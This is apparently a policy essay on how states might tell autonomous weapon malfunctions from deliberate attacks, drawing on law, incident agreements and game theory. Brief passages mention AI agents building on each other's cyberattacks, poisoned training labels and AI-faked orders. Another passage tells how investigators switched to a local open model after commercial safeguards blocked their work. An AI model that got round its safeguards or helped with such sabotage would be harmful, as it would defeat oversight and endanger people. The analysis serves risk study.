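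Their other concern, that AI-generated disinformation could hide the culprit, also applies to missiles. A third state that wanted the neighbour to retaliate could fake a radio message in which an admiral orders the sinking. The neighbour would then have to doubt even an intercepted order, which would otherwise be some of its strongest evidence.

Sabotage could also become harder to trace. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that, in tests, one AI model used progress that a different model had already made in attacking a system. If two states broke into the same drones this way, investigators could find traces of both and blame the wrong one.

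AI can also help investigators, as Hugging Face's quick analysis showed. The company first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then used an openly available model on its own computers. A navy should have such a model ready before an attack, particularly since it would not want to send classified sonar recordings to an outside company.

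### Days to decide, months to investigate

Governments have often responded to attacks within days. In August 1964, the United States bombed North Vietnam the day after a reported attack on two American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin, which most historians now think never took place. In 2019, President Trump ordered and then cancelled a strike on Iran within about a day of Iran shooting down an American drone. Some responses have taken longer. The United States fired cruise missiles at targets in Afghanistan and Sudan 13 days after al-Qaeda bombed two of its embassies in 1998, and India bombed a site in Pakistan 12 days after a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police in February 2019.

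Military inquiries usually take much longer than that. On 3 May 2023, a US airstrike in Syria killed a civilian instead of the al-Qaeda leader it was aimed at. CENTCOM's *May 3, 2023 Investigation Findings* (2024) says the military ordered a joint investigation on 6 June. Task & Purpose reports that investigators conducted more than 40 interviews and finished in November. The military announced the findings on 2 May 2024, almost a year after the strike, even though the investigators were studying their own country's forces and could question the people involved. The Pentagon had still not released the findings of its Minab inquiry by 26 November 2026, more than eight months after the missile hit the school, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*.

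The neighbour doesn't need a complete explanation before it decides. It can study the pattern of the attack within hours and spend the next few days watching whether the rival prepares for war. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July, 11 days after the attack began and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. If a cooperative navy could recover its drones and read their logs about as quickly, it might show within two weeks that nobody gave a command to fire.

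Tracing false labels in the training data to a foreign saboteur could take months. But retaliating against the drones' owner would be a mistake whether the drones had malfunctioned or a third state had sabotaged them, so the neighbour could decide to hold fire before anyone knew which had happened.

Two weeks is a long time for a government that expects another attack tomorrow. Keeping its ships away from the drones would allow more time, but it would mean giving up the right to sail through those waters, which may be what the rival wanted if the attack was deliberate.

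## Admitting a malfunction and being believed

The drones' owner could shorten the neighbour's wait by announcing at once that the drones had malfunctioned. But a government that had ordered the sinking would have good reason to announce the same thing, and a government would lose little by saying it whether or not it was true.

### What the announcement is worth

Suppose that 95 per cent of governments would announce a malfunction after a real one, and 80 per cent would announce one after an attack they had ordered (both figures are invented). The announcement is only about 1.2 times as likely after a malfunction as after an ordered attack. If the odds that the attack was deliberate were 2.5 to 1 beforehand, as in the earlier illustration, the announcement lowers the probability of intent, *q*, from 0.71 to 0.68.

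Admitting a malfunction is more credible if a deliberate attacker would have wanted the attack to be seen as intentional. A government that sinks two ships to drive its neighbour out of disputed waters needs the neighbour to understand the threat, and an apology would make the threat less clear. If only 40 per cent of deliberate attackers would blame the software, *q* falls to 0.51. But an attacker can also apologise in public and trust the neighbour to recognise the threat anyway.

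A weapon's owner doesn't always admit a malfunction. No model in Payne's simulated crises disclosed an accident to its opponent, and a real navy might keep quiet for fear that enemies would exploit the fault. Owners that do speak often get the cause wrong at first, as India did when it called the BrahMos launch a technical malfunction and later blamed three officers. Such a correction can come from an honest inquiry, but to a suspicious neighbour it makes the first account look like a lie. The owner would do better to announce only what it knows, for instance that no commander gave an order to fire, and to say the cause is undetermined until its engineers have investigated.

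### Acts that cost a deliberate attacker more

The owner can also do something that a deliberate attacker would be unwilling to do. Let *b* be what the owner gains if its neighbour believes it and holds fire. An act distinguishes an innocent owner from an attacker if the innocent owner would lose less than *b* by doing it and the attacker would lose more than *b*. If both would lose the same amount, the act is not evidence of intent, however large the loss.

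Paying compensation doesn't prove that an attack was an accident, because ten million dollars costs a state the same whether or not it ordered the attack. An attacker that has already got what it wanted may gladly pay to end the quarrel. Paying may still calm the neighbour's public. A state that has promised to pay for every accident also makes its own deliberate attacks more expensive, since it would have to pay for those too or admit to them.

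Grounding the drones hurts an attacker more if it planned further attacks. If it wanted to sink only two ships, it can call the fleet home the next morning and lose little. An innocent owner may lose a good deal, because the drones were guarding its coast and a crisis is a bad time to leave it unguarded. Grounding is therefore modest evidence about whether the sinking was deliberate. But it removes the neighbour's strongest reason for striking quickly, the fear that the drones will fire again tomorrow. The neighbour would want to check, and it can count drones tied up in a harbour more easily than it can be sure that none are left at sea.

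Releasing genuine drone logs would hurt an attacker most, because they might contain the order to attack. Suppose 40 per cent of innocent owners would release their logs and 2 per cent of attackers could release convincing forgeries. Releasing the logs then lowers *q* from 0.71 to 0.11. Refusing raises it only to 0.80, because most innocent owners would also refuse. They have military reasons to do so, since an enemy could learn from a sonar log what the drones can hear and what confuses them. If 20 per cent of attackers could forge convincing logs, releasing the logs would lower *q* only to 0.56.

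The owner could make forgery harder by having each drone compute a short digital fingerprint of its log and send it to a neutral state before anyone has time to edit the log. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the log's contents, but changing even one entry would produce a different fingerprint. After an attack, the neutral state could confirm that the released log matched. An undersea drone would have to transmit soon after firing, which it may be unable to do. A match would also prove only that nobody had changed the log since the fingerprint was computed. A government planning an attack could have given its instructions weeks earlier, outside the system that keeps the log.

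Outside inspectors are the most intrusive option, but they are harder to fool because they can ask for records the owner did not choose to show. The treaty banning chemical weapons deals with a similar problem through "managed access", which lets a state cover sensitive equipment while inspectors do their checks. Inspectors of an undersea drone might replay its sonar recordings through its AI model on the navy's computers, without taking a copy of the model. An innocent navy might accept inspectors from a neutral country but refuse them from the neighbour.

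Other governments also notice how the owner treats the people involved. In March 2023 a Russian fighter brought down an American surveillance drone over the Black Sea. The pilot received a medal, which would have made a later apology hard to believe.

### The missile over the Black Sea

Six months earlier, over the same sea, Britain had accepted a Russian explanation that was probably false. On 29 September 2022, two armed Russian Su-27 fighters intercepted an unarmed RAF Rivet Joint, which listens to radio and radar signals, in international airspace. Three weeks later, in *Ukraine Update* (2022), defence secretary Ben Wallace told Parliament that one of the fighters had released a missile during the encounter, which lasted about 90 minutes. Wallace had written to the Russian defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, and suspended the patrols until Russia replied.

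The Russian defence ministry answered on 10 October that it had investigated and found a technical malfunction of the fighter. Britain welcomed the ministry's acknowledgement that the encounter had taken place in international airspace. Wallace told MPs that Britain did not consider the incident a deliberate escalation and that "our analysis concurs that it was due to a malfunction". The opposition's spokesman, Luke Pollard, replied that the malfunction had been confirmed and the incident resolved.

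American documents that leaked in 2023 described the same incident as "a near shoot-down". US defence officials told the New York Times that the pilot had misread an order from the ground and that the missile had not launched properly. The British ministry responded that much of the reporting on the leaked documents was untrue, manipulated or both. That September three senior Western defence sources gave the BBC a fuller account, which RNZ's *Russian pilot fired at British spy plane, incident covered up as 'malfunction'* (2023) republished. The account relied on Russian radio traffic that the British aircraft had intercepted.

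By this account, a ground controller radioed words to the effect of "you have the target". One pilot took this as permission to fire and launched a missile, which flew but failed to lock on. The other pilot thought they didn't have permission, swore at his colleague and asked what he was doing. The first pilot then released a second missile, which simply fell from the wing. Wallace had mentioned only one missile.

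The sources are anonymous, and Britain has not released the recordings. If the sources are right, no malfunction caused the firing, although a fault may explain why the second missile fell. The pilot misunderstood a badly worded message, and the Russian leadership had not ordered an attack, so the firing would still be accidental escalation. Britain's public statement would have been wrong about the cause but right about Russia's intent, which was the basis for Britain's decision not to retaliate.

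Britain probably had better evidence than Russia's word. The Rivet Joint intercepts communications, and RNZ reports that its crew would have been able to hear the pilots. An argument between two pilots over whether they may fire is strong evidence that nobody had planned the attack. (The neighbour in the undersea case can't expect similar evidence from drones.) Wallace told MPs that some matters were too sensitive to discuss in the House and that he briefed the party leaders on them privately.

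The word "malfunction" suited both governments. Russia did not have to admit that a pilot had nearly killed up to 30 people because of a vague order. Britain did not have to reveal what it could overhear, or explain to its public why it was doing so little about an attempt to shoot down its aircraft. A government and its voters may be able to accept a broken missile rail even if an attempted killing would make them furious.

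Britain resumed the flights with armed fighter escorts rather than rely on the explanation for its crews' safety. It told Russia in advance so that the escorts would not come as a surprise. Both steps made sense whether the cause had been a fault, a misunderstanding or an order.

A false explanation is harmful, though, because mechanics would look for a fault in the aircraft when the remedy for a misread order is clearer language between pilots and controllers. Russia may have fixed the language problem privately, but Britain had no agreed way to ask for that once both governments had blamed the equipment. People who saw only the public statements were also misled about how often Russian missiles go off by themselves.

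### The same excuse after a probing attack

A state that wants to test its neighbour's defences can use the arrangement that calmed the Black Sea incident. It might send a few drones against a patrol boat to see which radars switch on, which ships respond and how long the government takes to decide. It would then announce a malfunction. The excuse doesn't have to be believable, because the attacker has already learned what it wanted, and a victim that fears a war may accept an explanation it doubts.

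Some claims of malfunction are true, so refusing them all would be a poor defence. A victim can instead accept the explanation on condition that the rival grounds the drones, pays for the damage, and reports what was wrong and when the repair will be finished, all of which would be reasonable after a real malfunction. The victim can also tell the rival privately what it knows while accepting the public version.

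Promising a repair is useful because it makes the excuse harder to use again. In the earlier illustration, if the owner announces a repair that makes malfunctions ten times rarer, the chance that the next attack is deliberate rises from 71 to 96 per cent. The neighbour should not fully trust the repair, but even if it thinks the repair is as likely to have failed as to have worked, the chance still rises to 82 per cent. An owner whose drones attack a second time has either failed to fix them or lied about the first attack, and either gives the neighbour grounds for a firmer response.

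An honest owner may therefore hesitate to promise much. If its engineers have not found the fault, withdrawing the drones would be safer than announcing that they are fixed.

### What the owner owes under international law

A malfunction may show that nobody intended an attack, but the state that owns the weapon may still be legally responsible. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the general rules in 2001. A state is responsible when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its obligations. A navy's conduct is attributable to its state even when an officer exceeds instructions, and it would be hard to argue that drones the navy deployed are different. The general rules do not require intent or negligence, but the specific obligation may.

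The obligation here is the UN Charter's ban on using force against other states, except in self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". On a strict reading, no one was attacking the owner when two warships sailed harmlessly past, so firing the missiles was unlawful however carefully the navy had built the drones.

Some states and lawyers have been more forgiving. After the cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, the United States suggested that it might not be legally responsible if it had mistakenly believed it was under attack, and Britain, France, Japan and several others seemed to agree. The international lawyer Marko Milanovic has tentatively argued that an honest and objectively reasonable mistake might be excusable when a state has to defend itself on the spot. A mistake is objectively reasonable if a sensible state with the same information could have made it.

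Lawyers have only begun to apply this standard to autonomous weapons. It has to cover decisions made months before the attack, because no person decided to launch the missiles at the time. Under one proposal, the owner would have to show that it had trained the drones on enough good data, tested them in development and in realistic conditions, and reviewed whether they could obey the laws of war. It should also have demanded very high confidence in their performance, hired people to try to hack them, and tested them against another fleet's drones. If states thought these additional steps went beyond what is reasonable, they could adopt a stricter standard of "abundance of caution" that required them.

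The undersea drones' owner would probably fail this stricter standard. Warships have a right of innocent passage and use it regularly, so a navy that never tested its drones on them has little excuse. Rarer errors are harder to judge, because ruling them out can take millions of test encounters, and a court would have to decide how many of those could be simulated. Until states agree on that, owners can largely decide for themselves what counts as "very high confidence".

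An owner might instead plead *force majeure*, which excuses a state when an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond its control makes it materially impossible to meet its obligation. The plea fails if the state's own conduct, such as a coding mistake, helped to cause the situation, or if the state had accepted the risk. The plea is stronger if a third state sabotaged the weapon, particularly if the saboteur broke in after testing and got past good security. Even then, an opponent could argue that anyone who sends armed drones to sea has accepted the risk of hacking. The plea would also be weak if two fleets provoked each other, because so many states now operate undersea drones that such encounters are foreseeable.

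Believing the owner's account also affects what the victim can lawfully do. Self-defence is lawful only when force is necessary, and a state that accepts that the sinking was an accident and the drones are switched off can hardly claim that it needs to bomb their base. It can still demand compensation and take countermeasures short of force, such as suspending some of its own obligations to the owner. Because being believed weakens the victim's legal case for force, the owner should contact the victim immediately and may need to share its technical evidence. Under the reasonableness standard, the owner would also have to prove that its mistake was reasonable.

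Supporters of settling these rules in advance hope that victims would react more predictably. A government that had just lost ships would know what it was entitled to and what the other side had to hand over. It could present a legal claim to its public as a response, instead of having to choose between a military strike and doing nothing. This is plausible but untested, and in the historical cases a victim's relations with the attacker seem to have mattered more than the law.

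The choice of standard also affects whether owners tell the truth. An owner has a reason to deny a malfunction if admitting one always means guilt, but if a reasonable malfunction removes all liability, every deliberate attacker can claim one as a defence. Liability without fault avoids part of this problem, because the owner pays the same whether it was careful or careless and does not have to confess to anything. States accepted such a rule for damage that space objects cause on the ground. In 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor, Cosmos 954, scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada, and in 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay three million Canadian dollars. Some scholars have proposed strict liability for serious violations of the laws of war by autonomous weapons, but states have not adopted it.

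### An agreement on autonomous incidents

Law mostly settles who pays after an incident. In the CNAS paper, Horowitz and Scharre also want to prevent incidents, and propose an agreement on those involving autonomous systems, modelled on the one the American and Soviet navies used for ships and aircraft. It could include rules of behaviour that other states can observe, notice of deployments, markings on autonomous vehicles and a hotline.

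The rules would be most useful when two fleets of drones meet. If both navies had agreed on a minimum distance, A's drones would not have approached B's with active sonar. An agreement never to answer jamming with gunfire would have stopped the exchange at the jamming. The two warships would have been safe only if the navies had agreed that drones never fire first and the drones had followed that rule, because a rule that permits self-defence leaves the drones' software to determine what counts as an attack. A navy that agrees never to fire first lets an attacker shoot first, which may be tolerable when only a drone is at risk.

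Autonomous systems follow their programming rigidly. Horowitz and Scharre consider this dangerous in a crisis, but some rigidity helps navies comply with an incidents agreement. A navy can program the agreed distance into every drone with a single update, whereas it has to train each new captain to keep that distance.

If navies announced where they deploy undersea drones, foreign captains could avoid those areas or pass through them more carefully. These drones are valuable partly because nobody knows where they are, so a navy would probably announce a large area and reveal nothing more. It could also abuse the system by announcing drones in waters it wanted others to leave, whether or not it had sent any.

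A surface drone could carry a special light, or broadcast that it has no crew, so that a captain would know not to expect it to understand a gesture or a warning shot. An underwater drone would have to mark itself with sound, which would give away its position. Marking can also help a dishonest owner. Once others know a vessel is autonomous, "the software did it" becomes a more plausible excuse, so a government planning an attack might want its vessels marked, and might even mark one that people were steering.

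Statements made over a hotline do little to prove intent, but the neighbour can also use it to ask the owner to switch off the other drones immediately. The owner could answer within minutes, and the neighbour would not have to trust the answer because it could see over the next few hours whether the drones had stopped. For this to work, the owner needs a duty officer on the hotline with the authority to shut down the fleet, and a link that still reaches it.

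### The record of the 1972 agreement

American and Soviet ships and aircraft harassed each other throughout the 1960s, and some collided. In the Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972, the two navies promised to keep clear of each other's formations, use agreed signals when manoeuvring close together, and not simulate attacks on each other's ships. They would also give three to five days' notice of activities that might endanger ships or aircraft. Officers from both navies met every year to review incidents.

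The agreement did not end confrontation. During the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973, Soviet ships rehearsed attacks on American aircraft carriers in the Mediterranean. But the fleets avoided a clash, and in 1985 the US Navy secretary, John Lehman, reported that incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. Improved relations between the two countries in 1972 may explain some of the fall, but relations were bad again by 1985, and the navies were still meeting.

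The navies could do this because each had expensive ships and crews at risk, and because a captain who broke the rules had superiors who could discipline him. A drone fleet weakens both incentives. Losing a drone matters less than losing a crewed ship, and an annual meeting would need engineers who could explain why a drone had turned towards a foreign ship. The meeting would still be worth copying, because each navy would learn which mistakes the other's drones tend to make before a drone kills anybody.

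The wording would need to change as well. Soviet negotiators wanted fixed minimum distances in 1972, but the Americans resisted, and the agreement largely left commanders to judge what distance was safe. That judgement is difficult to program or to check from another ship. A distance in metres is easier to program and check, although a navy that knows the exact limit can keep its drones just outside it.

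The agreement also covered only the high seas, not the territorial waters where the neighbour's warships sank. In February 1988 two Soviet warships deliberately bumped the American ships Yorktown and Caron, which were claiming innocent passage off Crimea. The following year the two governments agreed on a common interpretation of the right of innocent passage. An agreement on autonomous weapons that guard coasts would have to cover territorial waters from the start.

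Britain's own incidents agreement with the Soviet Union, signed in 1986, did not prevent the missile release of 2022. Rules about dangerous flying can keep pilots from provoking each other, but they don't stop a pilot who believes he has permission to shoot, and much the same is true of a drone that has misclassified its target.

### American and Chinese arrangements

The United States and China have had less success with agreements of this kind. They set up regular talks on maritime safety in 1998, but when a Chinese fighter and an American spy plane collided in 2001, American diplomats spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials who would not take their calls. In 2014 the two countries joined other Pacific navies in a voluntary code for unplanned encounters at sea, and then agreed on their own rules for encounters between ships. They added rules for aircraft a year later.

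In December 2016 a Chinese navy crew seized an American underwater glider, an unarmed research drone, near the Philippines while its mother ship was recovering it. China returned it five days later, after American protests. Nobody was hurt, but the two navies had no shared understanding of how to treat such drones.

China suspended the maritime talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023 its defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the preceding decade. China blames American surveillance near its coast for such encounters and sees cutting off talks as a form of protest. A hotline that one side closes in protest will be unavailable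 when the neighbour in the undersea case needs it.

The Soviet comparison is therefore encouraging mainly for cases where both navies want fewer incidents. If one navy thinks that danger keeps the other away, better rules will not help much, and autonomous weapons may make that danger easier to create.

### Negotiations in late 2026

UN talks on autonomous weapons have moved slowly because their forum, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, works by consensus. Its review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, which the United States and Russia opposed, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The 128 member states instead gave a group of government experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and will decide afterwards whether it should be binding.

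The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing humanitarian law covers the technology. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign coalition, counted 98 states that supported negotiating a binding instrument or were open to it. The conference's Swiss president called the compromise a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the failure to agree on immediate negotiations. The main dispute is about the laws of war and human control over attacks. Even a strong treaty on those subjects might contain little about what two states at peace should do in the first hours after a malfunction.

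Two governments can agree on that by themselves, and the United States and China have begun to discuss parts of it. Their only official talks on AI under President Biden were in Geneva in May 2024 and covered military uses. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch, because the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to start a new dialogue, but by September the two countries had gone more than two years without official AI talks, according to Xiao (2026), *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*.

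Later in September, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence". The sentences announcing the channel don't define "incident". If the channel is for cyberattacks and runaway commercial models, it may connect the wrong offices when a drone sinks a ship.

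The two militaries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes the one-page Chinese statement as light on details. Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026) reports that officers from both sides met in Washington on 2 and 3 November and discussed additional channels and faster ways to communicate. The memorandum was still under negotiation in mid-November. Церковный's *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* (2026) relays a South China Morning Post report that disagreements inside the US administration were slowing the talks.

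Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a human (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither government has explained how this will work.

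Much depends on what "involved" and "major" mean. An officer who activated the undersea drones months ago was involved in some sense, and two missiles may not amount to a major operation. A stricter reading would rule such drones out, and if both states kept to it, there would be fewer malfunctions to explain. But a state that had promised to keep a person in every decision would be harder to believe when it said nobody had ordered an attack, because it would also be admitting to breaking its promise.

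## Whether a rival's predictability makes a state safer

Hotlines and incident agreements give two governments a way to cope with a malfunction. The claim that a state is safer when its rival's autonomous weapons are predictable goes further, because it gives the state an interest in how well its enemy designs and tests them. The argument for it has five premises:

1. A rival's autonomous weapons will sometimes attack although nobody ordered them to.
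2. The victim cannot always tell that nobody ordered the attack.
3. Some victims will retaliate.
4. The retaliation will harm both states.
5. Making the rival's weapons more predictable will prevent more harm than it causes.

Someone could accept the argument up to its last premise and still reject the conclusion, because a more predictable rival may also be more dangerous. A state worried about malfunctions could also change its own conduct instead of waiting for its rival to improve.

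### Whether the rival would fix its weapons anyway

Armed forces have their own reasons to prevent malfunctions. Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) objects that warnings about AI often assume militaries will act against their own interests. "Most important, militaries want their systems to work," he writes, and a weapon with large safety flaws does not work well. Commanders also want to keep control of their weapons, especially the most destructive ones. Horowitz is writing mainly about nuclear forces, but if the same is true of undersea drones, their owner will fix most of the faults for its own sake, and the neighbour does not need to intervene.

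Haste can defeat that motive. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Scharre gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. The Pentagon wanted the Osprey to work, but the programme was under pressure to keep to its schedule and carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. In April 2000 that condition caused a crash that killed 19 service members. Scharre adds that armed forces accept accidents as part of the job, citing the more than 5,000 US service members who died in accidents unrelated to war between 2006 and 2020.

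A state and its neighbour can also mean different things when they say a weapon "works". To the navy that owns them, coastal drones work if they sink raiders. The navy would rather they didn't also sink a harmless foreign warship, since that could start a crisis. But the dead would be foreigners, so the navy will probably count only part of the harm when it decides how much to spend on testing, much as a factory owner does when smoke drifts into the next country. The neighbour bears the rest, so it can't rely on the navy's self-interest to produce enough testing.

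The two authors' views are closer than they first seem. Horowitz expects the danger to be greatest when militaries are enthusiastic enough about an AI system to deploy it before researchers have solved its safety problems. He thinks this is most likely early on, when people trust a technology more than it deserves. Undersea drones running newly trained models would be in that position.

### Whether the victim would recognise the mistake and hold back

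Horowitz and Scharre accept in the CNAS paper that governments have always had to wonder whether a foreign commander was acting on orders. One could therefore hope that rivals will learn to recognise accidents caused by each other's drones, as they have sometimes recognised accidents caused by crews.

*Maintaining Cooperation in Noisy Environments* (Au and Nau, 2006) describes a program that tried to tell its opponent's accidents from deliberate changes. Au and Nau entered it in a tournament where 165 programs met repeatedly and chose each time whether to cooperate. Each move had a one-in-ten chance of being reversed. The program worked out rules that described how its opponent usually behaved. When a move broke one of those rules, the program carried on as before for a few rounds. If the odd behaviour stopped, the program treated it as an accident, and if it continued, as a change of policy.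 The best version came third, behind two programs that each had a team of helper programs giving it points.

The method succeeded because most of the opponents followed clear patterns. The opponents erred as often as before, and only their errors became easier to spot, which is good support for the idea that a state is safer with a predictable rival. But the program had data on many earlier moves and lost only points by waiting. The neighbour may never have seen the drones fire at anything, and it could lose another ship while it waits.

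Victims also hold back more often than the argument might suggest. Accidental wars are rare, and ordinary people can be patient when they know that accidents happen. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had 384 people play games in pairs, choosing repeatedly whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting meant withholding a benefit from the other player. In most versions, chance reversed one choice in eight. Where the rewards made lasting cooperation possible, players kept cooperating 63 to 77 per cent of the time after a partner's first defection, compared with 13 to 42 per cent in similar games without errors. The most successful strategies did not punish a first defection.

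These players knew exactly how often accidents happened, and a defection cost them at most about 27 cents. Even so, between 23 and 37 per cent retaliated immediately. The argument depends only on some governments retaliating after losing two warships and several hundred sailors, which seems a safe assumption.

### How one error spreads

The harm might still be small. The neighbour could bomb the drones' base, and the owner, knowing its drones had fired first, could choose not to retaliate. A single strike might even help by pushing the owner to repair the drones. Much depends on how the owner responds, and game theorists have studied such exchanges for decades using the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

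In each round of this game, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate, by leaving the other side's forces alone, or defect, by attacking them. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single round, a player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but over many rounds both do better if they keep cooperating. A simple rule called tit-for-tat can keep the peace. A player following it cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move.

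Suppose that A and B both play tit-for-tat, but each does the opposite of what it intended in 1 per cent of rounds. Either can make the first mistake, so it comes after about 1/(0.01 + 0.01) = 50 rounds on average. If A attacks by mistake, B retaliates in the next round, while A copies B's last peaceful move and cooperates. A then retaliates for B's retaliation, while B cooperates. They keep taking turns attacking until one of them makes another error, which may restore peace or lead both to attack at the same time.

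In the long run they spend a quarter of their rounds at peace, half trading blows and a quarter attacking each other simultaneously. Trading blows brings 5 and 0 points in turn, or 2.5 on average, so each player's overall average is

¼ × 3 + ½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25

instead of the 3 points they would get from unbroken peace. As Murase and Baek (2020), in *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas*, point out, two players who chose at random would do equally well.

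Suppose both owners then make their weapons ten times more reliable, so that each errs in 0.1 per cent of rounds. The first error now comes after about 500 rounds, but the long-run average payoff is still 2.25. Feuds start less often but last longer, because two strict tit-for-tat players can return to peace only through another error. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that tit-for-tat performs drastically worse even at arbitrarily low error rates.

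Molander's remedy was for a player to cooperate sometimes even after an attack. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund developed the idea in 1992, and the strategy became known as generous tit-for-tat. How often the player should forgive depends on the payoffs. A rival that attacks a peaceful player once gains 2 points, because it gets 5 instead of 3. If the player then retaliates while the rival cooperates, the rival loses 3. If the player forgives a fraction *f* of attacks, the rival's expected loss is 3(1 − *f*), which equals its gain when *f* is one third. A player can therefore forgive up to a third of attacks before an occasional attack becomes profitable.

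The table compares strict players with players who forgive a third of attacks.

| Error rate of each player | Average wait for the first error | Both strict, first 100 rounds | Both strict, long run | Both forgive a third, long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 rounds | 2.62 | 2.25 | 2.97 |
| 0.1% | 500 rounds | 2.95 | 2.25 | 3.00 |

Forgiveness recovers nearly all the points lost to errors. An error now leads to two further retaliations on average before the feud ends. More reliable weapons help less, but they still help because no rivalry lasts forever. Over the first 100 rounds, strict players with the more reliable weapons average 2.95 points instead of 2.62.

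One player can get most of the benefit alone. If A forgives a third of attacks and B never forgives, then at a 1 per cent error rate A averages 2.92 points, slightly less than B's 2.97 but much more than the 2.25 it would get if it never forgave either. A can do this without B's agreement or any improvement in B's weapons, which matters for the argument about predictability.

But forgiveness does leave A worse off against a truly hostile rival. If B attacks in every round, a strict A soon attacks every time too and gets 1 point a round, while a forgiving A averages only 0.67. Against a forgiving A, B gets 2.33, which is still less than the 3 it would get from peace. Molander writes that some generosity need not expose a player to exploitation. This can only mean that a rival doesn't benefit from exploiting the player, because an unprovoked attack still hurts the player who is attacked.

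*How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* describes another remedy, contrition. A player that has attacked by mistake accepts the punishment without hitting back, so the feud ends after one exchange. In the undersea case, the drones' owner would have to let the neighbour bomb its base without replying. It would need to know quickly that its drones were at fault and have a public willing to accept the bombing, which few governments could count on.

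### How far states resemble the players

If weapons malfunction only a few times a century, two states will never play enough rounds to reach the long-run average. The game is a better model of the small encounters that rivals have every week, such as close passes, jamming and stray drones. In these encounters, one error is more likely to affect how the rivals treat each other for months afterward.

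States also have more choices than the players. They can answer a sinking with a protest, a small strike or a large one, and they can talk. A government that replies to each blow with a slightly weaker one will end a feud without fully forgiving any of the blows. But players in the standard game always know what happened, so A knows that it attacked first, even if by accident. After the undersea clash between two fleets, each government had grounds to think the other had started it, so neither had reason to be contrite.

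The players are also equally strong, and both lose from a feud, whereas a powerful state may expect to win one. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) finds that forgiveness is essential when errors occur, but that others can exploit it if cooperation isn't valuable enough. Forgiveness also fails when most of the other players are already exploiters. A government would have to judge whether either condition applied before following the advice, and its generals and diplomats might well disagree.

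### Replies that leave no time to forgive

Forgiving an attack requires time for someone to decide against replying, and automated weapons can remove that time. If a round of the game lasts a day, two strict players with a 1 per cent error rate can expect their first mistake after about seven weeks. If their drones react to each other every second, they can expect it after 50 seconds. With drones that err a tenth as often, they can expect it after a little over eight minutes, which is probably still too short for a government to notice that anything is wrong.

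Software has already run out of control in this way outside of war. Defense One's *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War* describes two Amazon booksellers whose programs set prices based on each other's. One program charged 1.27059 times the other's price, and the other charged 0.9983 times the first's. Each round of changes raised the prices by about 27 per cent, until a textbook on flies cost more than $23.6 million. Neither rule was foolish on its own, and a person at either shop would have stopped the increases at perhaps a few hundred dollars.

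The same article describes a hypothetical conflict between two countries whose cyber defences automatically attack the source of any intrusion. One intrusion sets off a counterattack, which sets off another, and the exchange spreads to new networks. Even if officials notice early, whichever country stops first leaves itself open to the other. A person who steps in midway therefore can't decide as calmly as they could have at the start.

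Stock exchanges solved a similar problem after the "flash crash" of May 2010, when trading programs drove American share prices down by nearly 10 per cent in minutes. Regulators strengthened the rules that automatically halt trading when prices fall too fast. Scharre notes in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* that markets have a regulator that can impose a halt on everyone, while states would have to arrange a halt among themselves.

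A state can still make its own weapons stop. A navy could program its drones to withdraw after a first exchange of fire unless an officer orders them to continue. It would lose some drones to an enemy that kept shooting, and an enemy that knew the rule could use it to drive the drones away. But if the drones carry no people and guard only what the state could lose for an hour, these drawbacks seem minor compared with an unintended battle.

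Automation can also give leaders more time to think before they respond. Horowitz suggests that software would do this if it detected missile launches sooner. But leaders lose the extra time if they let another program respond immediately.

### Fewer errors or clearer ones

The argument holds only if predictability changes what victims do. One group of experiments separates the two meanings of "predictability" quite well. *It's the thought that counts* (Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber, 2015) used the game from *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, in which chance reversed one choice in eight, but this time showed players what their partners had intended as well as what had happened.

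| What players faced (high reward for cooperation) | Share of choices that were cooperative |
|---|---|
| One error in eight, intentions hidden | 59% |
| One error in eight, intentions visible | 75% |
| One error in sixteen, intentions hidden | 82% |
| No errors | 78% |

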